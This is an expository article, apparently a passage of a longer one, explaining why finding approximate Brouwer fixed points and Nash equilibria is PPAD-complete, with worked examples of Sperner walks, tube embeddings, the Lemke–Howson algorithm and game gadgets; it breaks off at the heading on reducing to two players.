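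Suppose L = 2 and we want a point that f moves by at most 0.01. Then 3h must be at most 0.01, so h = 1/300 is small enough. In two dimensions the grid has 300² = 90,000 squares, or 180,000 triangles, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. The same bound holds in ten dimensions, where the grid has 300¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ cubes. At a billion cubes a second, checking them all would take about 190 million years.

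Even in two dimensions, the grid becomes huge at high accuracy. An error of 10⁻³⁰ requires about 9 × 10⁶⁰ squares, yet the input only has to specify 30 decimal places. As Farina explains, the number of grid points along each side is proportional to 1/ε, while writing down ε takes only about log(1/ε) bits. End of the Line is difficult because of the same gap between a short description and a huge graph.

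### The complete reduction

The input to the approximate Brouwer problem is a circuit for f, an error ε and a Lipschitz constant L. The reduction works as follows:

1. Choose m so that 2ᵐ ≥ (L + 1)/ε, and use a grid of mesh 2⁻ᵐ. For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, m = 9 is enough.
2. Build a colouring circuit, which runs the circuit for f on a grid point and compares the result with the point itself.
3. Build S and P from the colouring circuit, and give them to a solver for End of the Line.
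4. Convert the endpoint that the solver returns into a three-coloured triangle, and output its corner of colour 0.

All of this takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit for f and the number of digits in L and 1/ε, because the reduction only writes down the rules for taking a step and does not follow the walk.

The input may give the wrong Lipschitz constant, and nobody can check a constant against every pair of points. Chen and Azar avoid relying on a promise that the input is valid by also accepting as a solution either a pair of points whose distance f stretches by more than a factor of L or a point that f sends outside the square. If f moves the point output in step 4 too far, then z₀ and one of the other two corners form such a pair, so the reduction can return them instead. End of the Line deals similarly with vertices where S and P disagree. Papadimitriou's original version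 instead restricted the functions so that every input describes a continuous one. An algorithm gives the displacement at each grid point, automatically replacing any illegal value, and interpolation determines f everywhere else.

The colouring also proves Brouwer's theorem for the square. We can choose a three-coloured triangle from each of a sequence of finer and finer grids. Some subsequence of these triangles converges to a single point, because the square is closed and bounded, and that point is a fixed point because f is continuous. The proof works even if f has no Lipschitz constant. But it uses infinitely many grids and gives no method for choosing the subsequence, so it does not show that the search for an exact fixed point is in PPAD.

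### More dimensions

In n dimensions there are n + 1 colours. A grid point has colour i if i is the first coordinate that is positive and that f does not increase, and colour 0 if there is no such coordinate. The proof of the error bound treated each coordinate separately, so the bound is still (L + 1)h.

The cells are now simplices. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022), which extends this method to functions whose values are sets, uses the Kuhn triangulation, a standard way of cutting each small cube into simplices. Each simplex comes from a path that starts at the cube's lowest corner and increases the coordinates by h one at a time, in any order, until it reaches the opposite corner. The n + 1 corners along the path form the simplex, and the n! possible orders give n! simplices that fill the cube. For n = 2, these are the two triangles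 on either side of the diagonal. Starting from a tetrahedron is more awkward because, as Papadimitriou notes, cutting the corners off a regular tetrahedron leaves an octahedron in the middle, not another tetrahedron.

With n = 10, each small cube contains 10! = 3,628,800 simplices, so the grid of mesh 1/300 has about 2 × 10³¹ in total. But 112 bits are enough to name any one of them, with 90 for the position of the cube and 22 for the order of the coordinates.

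A door is now a face whose corners have the colours 0 to n − 1. A simplex with all n + 1 colours has one door. A simplex with only the colours 0 to n − 1, one of them repeated, has two doors, because either of the two matching corners can be left out. The left-and-right rule becomes a sign for each door, + or −, determined by the orientation of the door's colours as seen from inside the simplex. Chen and Azar stress that a circuit must be able to compute this sign from the simplex alone and that the signs must be consistent along the path. Otherwise, a vertex could have two edges in or two edges out.

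Finding the first door takes more work than in the plane. The outer doors are on the face of the big cube where the last coordinate is 0. This face is an (n − 1)-dimensional cube with its own Sperner colouring, and a door on it is a cell that has all n of its colours. Finding the first door is therefore the same problem in n − 1 dimensions.

Su solves this by joining the walks in different dimensions. In three dimensions, the combined walk begins at the corner (0,0,0) and follows an edge of the cube until it reaches a segment with colours 0 and 1, which is a door into a square face. The walk continues across the face until it reaches a triangle with colours 0, 1 and 2, which is a door into the cube itself. If the walk comes out through a door on the boundary, it continues from there in the lower dimension. Every segment, triangle and tetrahedron still has at most two neighbours, so the route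 is a single line from the corner to a tetrahedron with all four colours.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives a detailed construction of this type for functions on a product of simplices, the natural domain for mixed strategies in games. The vertices of its graph are simplices of several dimensions. A polynomial-time algorithm can step between them in either direction using a rule due to Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman. If each player has n actions and the mesh is 1/d, the bound on the displacement is (L + 1)n(n − 1)/d. This is weaker than the bound for the cube, but adding only a few digits to d makes up for the difference.

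### Scarf's algorithm

The walk was a practical method for computing fixed points long before PPAD was defined. Mathematicians had used Sperner's lemma to prove Brouwer's theorem since the 1920s, but according to *First Algorithms for Approximating Fixed Points on the Unit Simplex* (Yang, 1999), no one had a systematic procedure for finding the completely coloured cells until the economist Herbert Scarf developed one. He published it as a discussion paper, *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (Scarf, 1966), and in a journal the next year.

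Scarf's proof uses finite sets of points instead of triangulations, as *Beyond Sperner's lemma* (Ivanov, 2019) explains. In a triangle, Scarf scatters many points and looks at "primitive sets" of three. Three points form a primitive set if the smallest triangle containing them, with sides parallel to those of the big triangle, has no other points inside it. When one point is removed from a primitive set, only one other point can replace it, except at the boundary, so the algorithm can move from one primitive set to the next just as the walk moves between rooms. It stops at a primitive set with all the colours, which gives an approximate fixed point.

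Scarf showed that the procedure always stops by borrowing an argument from Lemke and Howson's algorithm for two-player games. The argument is purely combinatorial and does not require the error to shrink at each step. The walk may well pass through cells where f moves points further than it did in earlier cells. Harold Kuhn replaced Scarf's primitive sets with simplices and triangulations in 1968 and 1969.

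Scarf mainly wanted to compute equilibrium prices for models of an economy. According to INFORMS's *Herbert E. Scarf*, the resulting book, *The Computation of Economic Equilibria*, written with Terje Hansen, won the 1973 Lanchester Prize for operations research. An algorithm of this kind only needs the colours of points next to its path, so it does not have to colour the whole grid in advance. Su notes that it can therefore finish long before visiting every cell, although the number of cells is the only general limit on the number of steps.

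## How can any line be hidden inside a continuous function?

Walking through Sperner's triangles turns a fixed-point problem into a graph of lines, which puts the problem in PPAD. To show that the problem is also PPAD-hard, we take any circuits S and P and build a continuous function whose approximate fixed points reveal the endpoints of the graph they define. Papadimitriou did this in three dimensions in 1994, and Daskalakis and colleagues later simplified the construction. They draw the graph inside a cube as thin tubes. The function pushes points in one direction outside the tubes and in three other directions inside them, and these pushes cancel out only where a tube ends.

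### Four colours for four directions

Cut the unit cube into small cubes, or cubelets, with 2ᵐ along each side, where m = n + 4. Each cubelet has a position (i, j, k), with coordinates from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1, and one of four colours. The colour determines how f moves the cubelet's centre:

| Colour | Displacement of the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | (α, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, α, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, α) |
| 0 | (−α, −α, −α) |

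Here α = 2⁻²ᵐ, which is much smaller than the width of a cubelet. Daskalakis's *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory Lecture 9* defines f between the centres by cutting the space between them into simplices. The displacement at a point x is a weighted average of the displacements at the corners of the simplex containing x.

Suppose that f moves x by at most 2⁻³ᵐ in each coordinate. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the total weights of the corners with each colour. The displacement at x is α(w₁ − w₀, w₂ − w₀, w₃ − w₀), so w₁, w₂ and w₃ each differ from w₀ by at most 2⁻³ᵐ/α = 2⁻ᵐ. The four weights add to 1, so each is close to 1/4 and none is zero. The simplex therefore has corners of all four colours. Since these corners are the centres of cubelets that share a grid point, every approximate fixed point is close to a grid point where all four colours meet.

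The colouring must ensure that this happens only at the endpoints of lines. The cubelets along the walls have fixed colours, which stop f from moving points out of the cube. The colour is 1 where i = 0, 2 where j = 0, 3 where k = 0, and 0 on the three opposite walls. Colour 0 would push some points out where these walls meet, so Daskalakis recolours a few cubelets there and checks that this creates no new place where four colours meet. Every interior cubelet has colour 0 unless a tube passes through it.

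Without tubes, the four colours would meet at exactly one grid point, (1, 1, 1), near the corner where the walls of colours 1, 2 and 3 come together. The tube for the known source starts in this corner and moves the meeting point to the other end of the source's line.

### A route for every edge

From here on, the unit of length is the side of a cubelet, and T = 2ᵐ − 3 is a height just below the ceiling. Read each vertex u as a number. If u is not isolated, the line passes through these points in turn:

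(8u+2, 3, 3) → (8u+6, 3, 3) → (8u+6, 8u+6, 3) → (8u+6, 8u+6, T) → (3, 8u+6, T) → (3, 8u+10, T)

If there is an edge from u to v, the line continues from there to the start of v's route:

(3, 8u+10, T) → (8v+2, 8u+10, T) → (8v+2, 8u+10, 3) → (8v+2, 3, 3)

The route for vertex 0 starts closer to the corner than the other routes do, at (2, 2, 2), and its first two bends are at (6, 2, 2) and (6, 6, 2).

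Take the line 00 → 11 → 10, or 0 → 3 → 2 in ordinary numbers, with 01 isolated. Then n = 2 and m = 6, so there are 64 cubelets along each side and T = 61. The line goes through these points:

| Part of the graph | Points on the route |
|---|---|
| Vertex 0 | (2, 2, 2), (6, 2, 2), (6, 6, 2), (6, 6, 61), (3, 6, 61), (3, 10, 61) |
| Edge 0 → 3 | (26, 10, 61), (26, 10, 3), (26, 3, 3) |
| Vertex 3 | (30, 3, 3), (30, 30, 3), (30, 30, 61), (3, 30, 61), (3, 34, 61) |
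| Edge 3 → 2 | (18, 34, 61), (18, 34, 3), (18, 3, 3) |
| Vertex 2 | (22, 3, 3), (22, 22, 3), (22, 22, 61), (3, 22, 61), (3, 26, 61) |

The line ends at (3, 26, 61). Since 26 = 8 × 2 + 10, this point identifies vertex 2 as the sink.

The routes never collide because the long runs near the floor all go in the y direction and those near the ceiling all go in the x direction. For example, the run from (30, 30, 61) to (3, 30, 61) crosses 58 cubelets above the run from (18, 34, 3) to (18, 3, 3). Parallel runs are at least 4 cubelets apart, which leaves enough room for a tube around each one.

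### Wrapping the line in colours

Four cubelets surround each unit of the line. Two of them have colour 3 and the others have colours 1 and 2. Looking along the line, a cross-section of the tube and its surroundings might look like this, with the line at the centre:

```
0 0 0 0
0 1 2 0
0 3 3 0
0 0 0 0
```

Colours 1, 2 and 3 meet on the line, but the tube separates the line from colour 0. On the outside of the tube, colour 0 meets at most two of the other colours at any grid point. All four colours meet only where the tube stops. There, the last grid point on the line touches four cubelets of the tube on one side and four of colour 0 on the other. This happens at every sink and every source except 0.

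The tube for vertex 0 starts at (2, 2, 2), and the four cubelets behind that point also have colours 1, 2, 3 and 3. They join the tube to the walls of the same colours, so colour 0 never touches the start of the line. The cubelet at (1, 1, 1) now has colour 3 instead of 0, so the four colours no longer meet in the corner either.

The position of the two cubelets of colour 3 changes as the tube bends. If they are below the line at the start of u's route, they will be above it at the start of the next vertex's route. To colour the cubelets around a vertex, we would then have to know whether that vertex is an odd or even number of steps from the start, and there is no known fast way to find out. Twisting the tube back into a standard position would make four colours meet at the twist.

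The solution is to make every edge join an even-numbered vertex and an odd-numbered one. In *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory Lecture 8*, Daskalakis replaces each vertex u with two copies, u0 and u1, joined by an edge from u0 to u1. An edge from u to v becomes an edge from u1 to v0. The cubelets of colour 3 can then always go below the line at the start of an even vertex's route and above it at the start of an odd vertex's route. The line 0 → 3 → 2 already alternates between even and odd, so it needs no copies.

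### Finding a colour without following the line

The colouring circuit uses a cubelet's coordinates to compute which edge or vertex could have a tube there, then runs S and P to check whether that tube exists. It cannot trace the tubes because they may be exponentially long.

In the example, the cubelet (10, 33, 61) is near the ceiling, next to the line y = 34. Since 34 = 8 × 3 + 10, only an edge out of vertex 3 could pass by it. The circuit computes S(3) = 2 and P(2) = 3, so there is an edge from 3 to 2. The tube for this edge runs from x = 3 to x = 18, so it includes the cubelet. Since 3 is odd, the two cubelets of colour 3 are on the side where y is larger, and this cubelet has colour 1. If P(2) were anything other than 3, its colour would be 0.

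Each type of segment needs only a few such tests, so the colouring circuit is not much larger than S and P. A solver for approximate fixed points lets us find a grid point where four colours meet, and the coordinates of that point identify an endpoint of the original graph. Finding an approximate fixed point in three dimensions is therefore PPAD-hard. The problem is also in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

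This works only if the allowed error is extremely small. In the example, f moves no point by more than 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, in any coordinate, so an error of that size would make every point in the cube a valid answer. The proof uses an error of 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004, and the required error shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### Crossings in the plane

A single line can be drawn on paper without crossing itself, but the colouring circuit has to place each edge without access to the rest of the graph. Any vertex might come after any other, so the layout must reserve a route for every possible edge. This amounts to drawing a complete graph, in which every pair of vertices has an edge, and a complete graph with five or more vertices always has crossings when drawn in the plane.

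In two dimensions there are three colours, and ribbons replace the tubes. Two ribbons can't simply cross because, as Goldberg notes, all three colours would meet near the crossing, creating a solution that is not an endpoint. Papadimitriou left the two-dimensional case open, and Chen and Deng settled it fifteen years later by allowing two lines that meet to swap, so that each continues along the other's path.

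Their layout for a graph with N vertices puts vertex i at (0, 6i). An edge from i to j takes this route:

(0, 6i) → (3(Ni+j), 6i) → (3(Ni+j), 6j+3) → (0, 6j+3) → (0, 6j)

Every possible edge has its own vertical column, but the horizontal runs may cross other edges' columns. At each crossing, Chen and Deng switch the two paths by removing the four steps that touch the crossing point and adding two short detours around it. Two paths still enter the area around the crossing and two still leave it, so no line gains or loses an endpoint there.

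Take Chen and Deng's example, the line 0 → 2 → 1, with N = 3. The route from 0 to 2 goes up the column x = 6, where it crosses the route from 2 to 1 twice, at (6, 9) and (6, 12). After the reconnection:

- The path from vertex 0 goes up the column to (6, 9), turns left and ends at vertex 1.
- The path from vertex 2 goes right to (6, 12), turns up and comes back to vertex 2, so this vertex is now on a cycle.
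- The remaining pieces form another cycle, which contains none of the original vertices.

The graph looks quite different, but its endpoints are still 0 and 1.

With more than one line, the reconnection can also change which endpoints are connected. Suppose N = 4 and the lines are 0 → 2 and 3 → 1. Their routes cross once, at (6, 9). After the reconnection, the path from 0 ends at 1 and the path from 3 ends at 2. In three dimensions, the tubes preserve the original pairs, so, as Goldberg points out, finding the particular solution at the end of the known source's tube is PSPACE-complete.

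To find the steps near a crossing, a circuit only has to check whether two particular edges exist. Chen and Deng enlarge the grid by a factor of three to make room, then give colour 0 to the points on each path, colour 1 to the points immediately to its left, and colour 2 to almost everything else. Along a path, the points of colour 1 are too far from the points of colour 2 on the other side for a small triangle to contain both, so a triangle with all three colours can only occur at the end of a path. The known source again starts in a corner where the boundary colours prevent a solution. This proves that finding a three-coloured triangle is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng derive the same result for a discrete version of the two-dimensional Brouwer problem.

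### Why one dimension is easy

For a function f from [0,1] to itself, the displacement g(x) = f(x) − x satisfies g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Bisection evaluates g at the midpoint and keeps a half where g is still ≥ 0 at the left end and ≤ 0 at the right end. For f(x) = 1 − x², g(1/2) = 1/4, g(3/4) = −5/16 and g(5/8) = −1/64. These three evaluations narrow the search to the interval from 0.5 to 0.625, which contains the fixed point at about 0.618.

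If f has Lipschitz constant L, then after k halvings f moves every point in the remaining interval by at most (L + 1)/2ᵏ. With L = 2, reaching an error of 10⁻³⁰ takes 102 halvings, whereas the two-dimensional grid needed about 9 × 10⁶⁰ squares.

Halving an interval works because a single point separates the two halves, and the sign of g there shows which half to keep. We can also cut a square in half, and Sperner's lemma guarantees a three-coloured triangle in at least one half. But to find out which one, we would have to count the doors along the cut, which has exponentially many grid points. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that no method based only on evaluating the function can avoid exponentially many evaluations in two dimensions.

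### Many dimensions with short sides

A grid with short sides can also be exponentially large if it has many dimensions. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, defined a discrete fixed-point problem on a d-dimensional grid with 8 points along each side. Each point has one of d + 1 colours, and the colours on the boundary are fixed. A solution is a list of d + 1 points that have different colours and are all corners of one unit cube. The solution must list the points because a cube has 2ᵈ corners, too many to check quickly if only the cube were given.

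To prove that this problem is PPAD-complete, Chen and colleagues start with a hard two-dimensional coloured grid, with 2ⁿ points along each side, and fold it repeatedly. Folding the grid back and forth, like a long strip of paper, makes it shorter but adds a dimension. One fold turns a side with a(2b+1) + 5 points into two sides, with a + 5 and 4b + 3 points. With a = 10 and b = 1, for example, a side of 35 points becomes sides of 15 and 7.

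Each fold also introduces a new colour, which fills the space on one side of the paper, while an existing default colour fills the other side. All the colours can then meet only next to a place on the paper where the old colours already met. To turn a solution of the folded grid back into one of the original, we drop the point with the new colour and unfold the rest. The number of folds grows only in proportion to n, and each adds a modest number of gates to the colouring circuit. For n = 100, the final grid has 367 dimensions.

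With short sides, each coordinate of a grid point needs only three bits. In two or three dimensions, the number of bits per coordinate grows with n, and a small error in a coordinate can put a point in the wrong cell. Earlier proofs for games therefore applied only to equilibria with exponentially small errors, as Chen, Deng and Teng (2006) explain in *Computing Nash Equilibria*. The new grid let them prove that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player is PPAD-complete even for ε = 1/nᶜ, where c is any positive constant.

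However, when a coordinate is very close to a whole number, a calculation with approximate numbers may still round it down incorrectly and give the wrong grid point. Chen and colleagues deal with this by adding up the displacements at d³ points evenly spaced along a very short diagonal line.

1. Each coordinate passes at most one whole number along the diagonal. The points therefore round down to at most d + 1 different grid points, all in the same unit cube.
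2. At most d of the d³ points are close enough to a whole number for a misreading.
3. As in three dimensions, each of the first d colours pushes in the positive direction of its own coordinate, and the last colour pushes in the negative direction of all of them. Suppose the last colour is missing among the points read correctly. One of the other colours must then account for at least d² − 1 of these points. The misread points can cancel at most d of those pushes, so the total cannot be close to zero. A similar count applies if any other colour is missing.
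4. If the total is close to zero, the points read correctly must therefore include all d + 1 colours, and the grid points they round down to are a solution.

The sides can be even shorter if we embed the lines directly instead of folding a grid. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, a 2014 paper, places them on a cube with 2n + 1 dimensions and only two points per side. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) uses the first n coordinates for the current vertex, the next n for the following vertex, and one more bit to show whether the path is computing the next vertex or copying it. An edge from 00 to 11 becomes this path, which changes one bit at a time:

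00 00 0 → 00 10 0 → 00 11 0 → 00 11 1 → 10 11 1 → 11 11 1 → 11 11 0

Different paths never share a corner of the cube, but they can be close together. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) uses an error-correcting code to keep the paths a constant distance apart, which helps extend the hardness results to errors that do not shrink as the game grows.

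## Why is finding a Nash equilibrium as hard as End of the Line?

Nash turned each game into a continuous function whose fixed points are the game's equilibria. A method for finding fixed points therefore also finds equilibria, so finding an equilibrium is in PPAD. The converse, that a method for finding equilibria also finds fixed points, was not proved until 2005. The proof needs a game whose players, each interested only in their own payoff, compute an arbitrary function at equilibrium.

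### Nash's map

Take any choice of mixed strategies. For one player, let xⱼ be the probability of action j, let U be the player's expected payoff, and let Uⱼ be the payoff from switching to action j alone. Nash's map replaces xⱼ with

**yⱼ = (xⱼ + max(0, Uⱼ − U)) / (1 + Σₖ max(0, Uₖ − U))**

and does the same for every other player. Actions that beat the current strategy gain a bonus, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

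In the stag hunt, suppose that each hunter goes for the stag with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is then 1/2 for the stag, 1/8 for the hare, and 5/16 for the mixed strategy. Only the stag gets a bonus, which is 1/2 − 5/16 = 3/16, so its new probability is (1/2 + 3/16)/(1 + 3/16) = 11/19, or about 0.58.

At an equilibrium no action beats the current strategy, so all the bonuses are zero and the probabilities don't change. Conversely, suppose the probabilities don't change. U is an average of the payoffs of the actions in use, so at least one of these actions has a payoff of at most U. This action gets no bonus, so its probability stays the same only if the denominator is 1. All the bonuses are then zero, and no player can gain by deviating.

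An approximate fixed point also gives an approximate equilibrium, though with some loss of accuracy. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that if each of r players has n actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Nash's map has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + 2rn(n + 1), which is 25 for the stag hunt. They also showed that any point where the map changes no probability by more than ε²/(4n²(n + 1)) is an ε-Nash equilibrium. For ε = 0.01 and n = 2, this threshold is about 0.000002. Squaring ε roughly doubles the number of digits needed, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. The walk through simplices then finds such a point, so finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD for any fixed number of players.

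### The Lemke–Howson walk

In 1964, Lemke and Howson published a more direct method for two-player games that also gives an exact equilibrium. Papadimitriou later modelled PPAD partly on it.

The algorithm gives each action a non-negative weight instead of a probability. Alice's weights must be small enough that none of Bob's actions earns more than 1 against them, and Bob's weights must satisfy the same condition for Alice's actions. Dividing a player's weights by their total gives a mixed strategy.

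Number the actions of both players in a single list. Alice's weights have a label for each of her actions with weight 0 and for each of Bob's actions that earns exactly 1. Bob's weights have labels in the same way. If every number appears as a label, then every action is either unused or a best response, so the weights give an equilibrium. The only exception is the point where all the weights are 0, and the walk starts there:

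1. Choose one label and drop it, by raising the weight of that action from 0 until a new label appears.
2. If the new label is the one dropped at the start, stop.
3. Otherwise, the new label now appears twice, once for each player. Drop the older copy by changing the other player's weights, keeping that player's remaining labels, until another label appears. Return to step 2.

Here is a game in which Alice wants two coins to match and Bob wants them to differ:

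| | Bob: heads (3) | Bob: tails (4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads (1)** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice: tails (2)** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If we drop label 1 first, the walk takes four steps:

| Step | Alice's weights | Alice's labels | Bob's weights | Bob's labels | Repeated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | none |
| 1 | 1/2, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 1/2 | 2, 3 | 2 |
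| 3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 3, 4 | 0, 1/2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3 | 3, 4 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 2 | none |

Alice starts with heads, and Bob's best response is tails. Alice then raises her probability of tails until Bob is indifferent between the two actions, and Bob raises his probability of heads until Alice is indifferent too. Both players now choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the only equilibrium.

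After the first choice, the algorithm has no more decisions to make. A position with one repeated label has exactly two neighbours, one for each copy that could be dropped, so the positions form lines and cycles. This holds for nondegenerate games, in which no mixed strategy has more best responses than actions it uses. A standard way of breaking ties extends the algorithm to all other games. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, uses determinants to assign an index of +1 or −1 to each endpoint and shows that the two ends of a line always have opposite indices. This gives each line a direction, from its −1 end to its +1 end, and the starting point has index −1. A computer can find the next position, the previous one and the direction from the current position alone, so the positions form an instance of End of the Line.

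In the stag hunt, a solver may return a different equilibrium from the one the algorithm reaches. If we drop the label for Alice hunting stag, the line from the starting point ends where both players hunt stag. A second line runs from the equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 1/8 to the one in which both hunt hare. All three equilibria are valid answers, but the algorithm never reaches the mixed one, whichever label we drop first.

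This also proves that every two-player game has an equilibrium, without using Brouwer's theorem. Savani and von Stengel (2004) describe the proof as constructive and elementary in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*.

The algorithm usually works well in practice, but it does not always run in polynomial time. Savani and von Stengel (2006) settled this question, which had been open for forty years, in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*. They constructed games with d actions per player on which the walk is exponentially long for every choice of the first label. The permitted weights form two polytopes, and they chose polytopes whose corners have simple patterns of zeros and ones, so that the length of the walk follows a recurrence like that of the Fibonacci numbers. The longest walk grows in proportion to φ^(3d/2) and the shortest in proportion to φ^(3d/4),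 where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. For d = 100, φ^(3d/4) is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

Other methods solve these games easily, because each game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions. Anyone who guesses this can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to games in which one player has more actions than the other. On those games, trying the possible sets of actions one by one also takes exponential time on average.

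Finding inputs on which one algorithm is slow does not show that a problem is hard. In linear programming, the simplex algorithm also takes exponentially many steps on some inputs, but Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1979. His algorithm can solve all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it came about half a century after von Neumann proved that these games have equilibria. Chen and colleagues remark that, by analogy, one might have expected a fast algorithm for general two-player games half a century after Nash's theorem.

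### Players who do arithmetic

Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness by starting from the four-coloured cube, in which finding a grid point where all four colours meet is PPAD-hard. They build a game in which three players store the coordinates of a point, and other players compute how the function moves it. The payoffs allow an equilibrium only where the movements around the point cancel out.

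The game has many players, each with two actions, 0 and 1. Each player's payoff depends on the actions of at most three others, so the whole game has a short description. Such games are called graphical games. Each player v stores a number p[v] between 0 and 1, which is the probability that v plays 1.

Small groups of players, called gadgets, perform arithmetic on these numbers. The addition gadget has two input players, v₁ and v₂, an output player v₃, and a helper w. The payoffs to w and v₃ are as follows, and are 0 in all other cases:

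| Player | Payoff for playing 0 | Payoff for playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 for each of v₁ and v₂ that plays 1 | 1 if v₃ plays 1 |
| v₃ | 1 if w plays 1 | 1 if w plays 0 |

On average, w earns p[v₁] + p[v₂] from playing 0 and p[v₃] from playing 1, while v₃ wants to do the opposite of w. If p[v₁] = 0.3 and p[v₂] = 0.4, then w earns 0.7 from playing 0.

- If p[v₃] were 0.8, w would earn more from playing 1 and would always do so. Then v₃ would always play 0, and p[v₃] would be 0.
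- If p[v₃] were 0.6, w would always play 0. Then v₃ would always play 1, and p[v₃] would be 1.
- If p[v₃] = 0.7, w is indifferent between its two actions. If w plays each half the time, v₃ is indifferent too, and nobody gains by changing.

In equilibrium, v₃ therefore plays 1 with probability 0.7, the sum of the inputs. If the inputs are 0.7 and 0.6, w always earns more from playing 0, since p[v₃] cannot reach 1.3. Then v₃ always plays 1, so the gadget caps the sum at 1.

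Other gadgets change only w's payoff for playing 0. If that payoff is 1/2 whenever v₁ plays 1, the output is half of p[v₁]. If it is 1 whenever both v₁ and v₂ play 1, the output is p[v₁]p[v₂]. If w gains 1 from playing 0 when v₁ plays 1 and loses 1 when v₂ plays 1, the output is p[v₁] − p[v₂], or 0 if this is negative. The input players' payoffs do not depend on w or v₃, so the output of one gadget can serve as the input of another without affecting the first.

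The gadgets also work with small errors, but only in a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium. In a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses has an expected payoff within ε of that player's best action. When each hunter in the stag hunt goes for the stag with probability 1/16, neither can gain more than 1/256 by changing strategy. But the expected payoff from the stag is 1/16 lower than from the hare, so these strategies are well-supported only for ε of at least 1/16. In a well-supported equilibrium with ε = 0.01, the output of the addition gadget above lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The stricter condition does not change the difficulty much. If an ordinary approximate equilibrium has a small enough error, removing the actions with payoffs far below the best and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives a well-supported one.

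### The comparison gadget and its failures

The colouring circuit takes binary digits as inputs, so the game has to extract the digits of each coordinate, which requires comparisons. The comparison gadget has a single output player, d, who earns p[a] on average from playing 0 and p[b] from playing 1. If p[a] < p[b], d always plays 1, and if p[a] > p[b], d always plays 0.

To find the digits of 0.7, the game first compares it with 1/2. It is larger, so the first digit is 1, and subtracting 1/2 leaves 0.2. This is smaller than 1/4, so the second digit is 0, but larger than 1/8, so the third is 1. The result, 101, means that 0.7 lies in the sixth of eight equal intervals. Other gadgets act as AND, OR and NOT gates to run the colouring circuit on the digits.

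But if p[a] = p[b], d is indifferent and can play 1 with any probability. When a coordinate is exactly 1/2, its first "digit" might be 0.37. The logic gates work properly only if their inputs are 0 or 1, so the circuit could produce any result, and the game might have an equilibrium at a point far from any solution. With approximate equilibria, this can also happen when the numbers are only nearly equal.

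No comparison gadget could avoid this. Suppose one always output 0 in a tie. Fix p[b] = 1 and make player a copy the output player d, so that p[a] = p[d]. If p[a] = 1, there is a tie, so p[d] = 0 and p[a] must also be 0. If p[a] < 1, then p[d] = 1 and p[a] must be 1. Neither case is possible, so the game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. With the real gadget, the game has an equilibrium because d can play 1 in a tie.

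Daskalakis and colleagues deal with ties by repeating the calculation at many nearby points and averaging the results. The points form a cubic lattice with 41 points along each side, or 68,921 in total. If the cube has 2ᵐ cubelets along each side, neighbouring lattice points are α = 2⁻²ᵐ apart, so the whole lattice is much smaller than a cubelet. In each direction, at most one of the 41 coordinates is close enough to a boundary between cubelets to cause a misreading. At most 3 × 41² = 5,043 points are therefore unreliable, which leaves at least 63,878 reliable ones.

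The players who store the coordinates must match a copy of themselves plus the average displacement, which is possible only if that average is almost zero. The reliable points must then include all four colours, just as the points along a diagonal must in the high-dimensional grid. If a colour were missing, the reliable points would push some coordinate by more than 12,000α in total, but the unreliable points can cancel at most about 5,043α.

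All four colours therefore meet near the point the three players store, as the reduction requires. In d dimensions, such a lattice would have 41ᵈ points, so Chen and colleagues needed a different averaging method for the high-dimensional grid.

### Merging many players into a few

The game now has a huge number of players, while Nash's theorem is most familiar for games with only a few, described by a table of payoffs. To reduce the number, we divide the small players into groups and give each group one representative. Each representative's action is to choose a small player v from its group and an action for v. Suppose a representative chooses "v plays 0" with probability 0.0003 and "v plays 1" with probability 0.0007. Given that it chooses v, the probability of playing 1 is 0.7, so p[v] = 0.7.

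To keep the representatives from neglecting any of their small players, Daskalakis and colleagues pair up the representatives and add a second game with very high stakes. Each representative's small players are numbered. If both representatives in a pair choose the same number, the first wins a large amount M and the second loses M. If the first chose one number too often, the second would avoid it, and the first would then have no reason to choose it. In equilibrium, both choose all the numbers almost equally often. With 1,000 small players in each group and M = 100,000, each small player is chosen with probability between 0.00099 and 0.00101.

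The original payoffs are tiny compared with M, but they still determine how a representative divides the probability of choosing v between v's two actions. The stakes are the same for both actions, so only the original payoffs can make one better than the other.

Small players cannot share a representative if one affects the other's payoff, or if both affect the payoff of a third. The product gadget shows why the second condition is necessary. Its helper w earns a payoff when v₁ and v₂ both play 1, but a shared representative could act for only one of them at a time, so w would never earn this payoff. Because w's payoff depends on v₁, v₂ and v₃, these three players and w need four different representatives. Daskalakis and colleagues added players who copy numbers from one gadget to another, so that four representatives are enough for the whole game.

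### From four players to two

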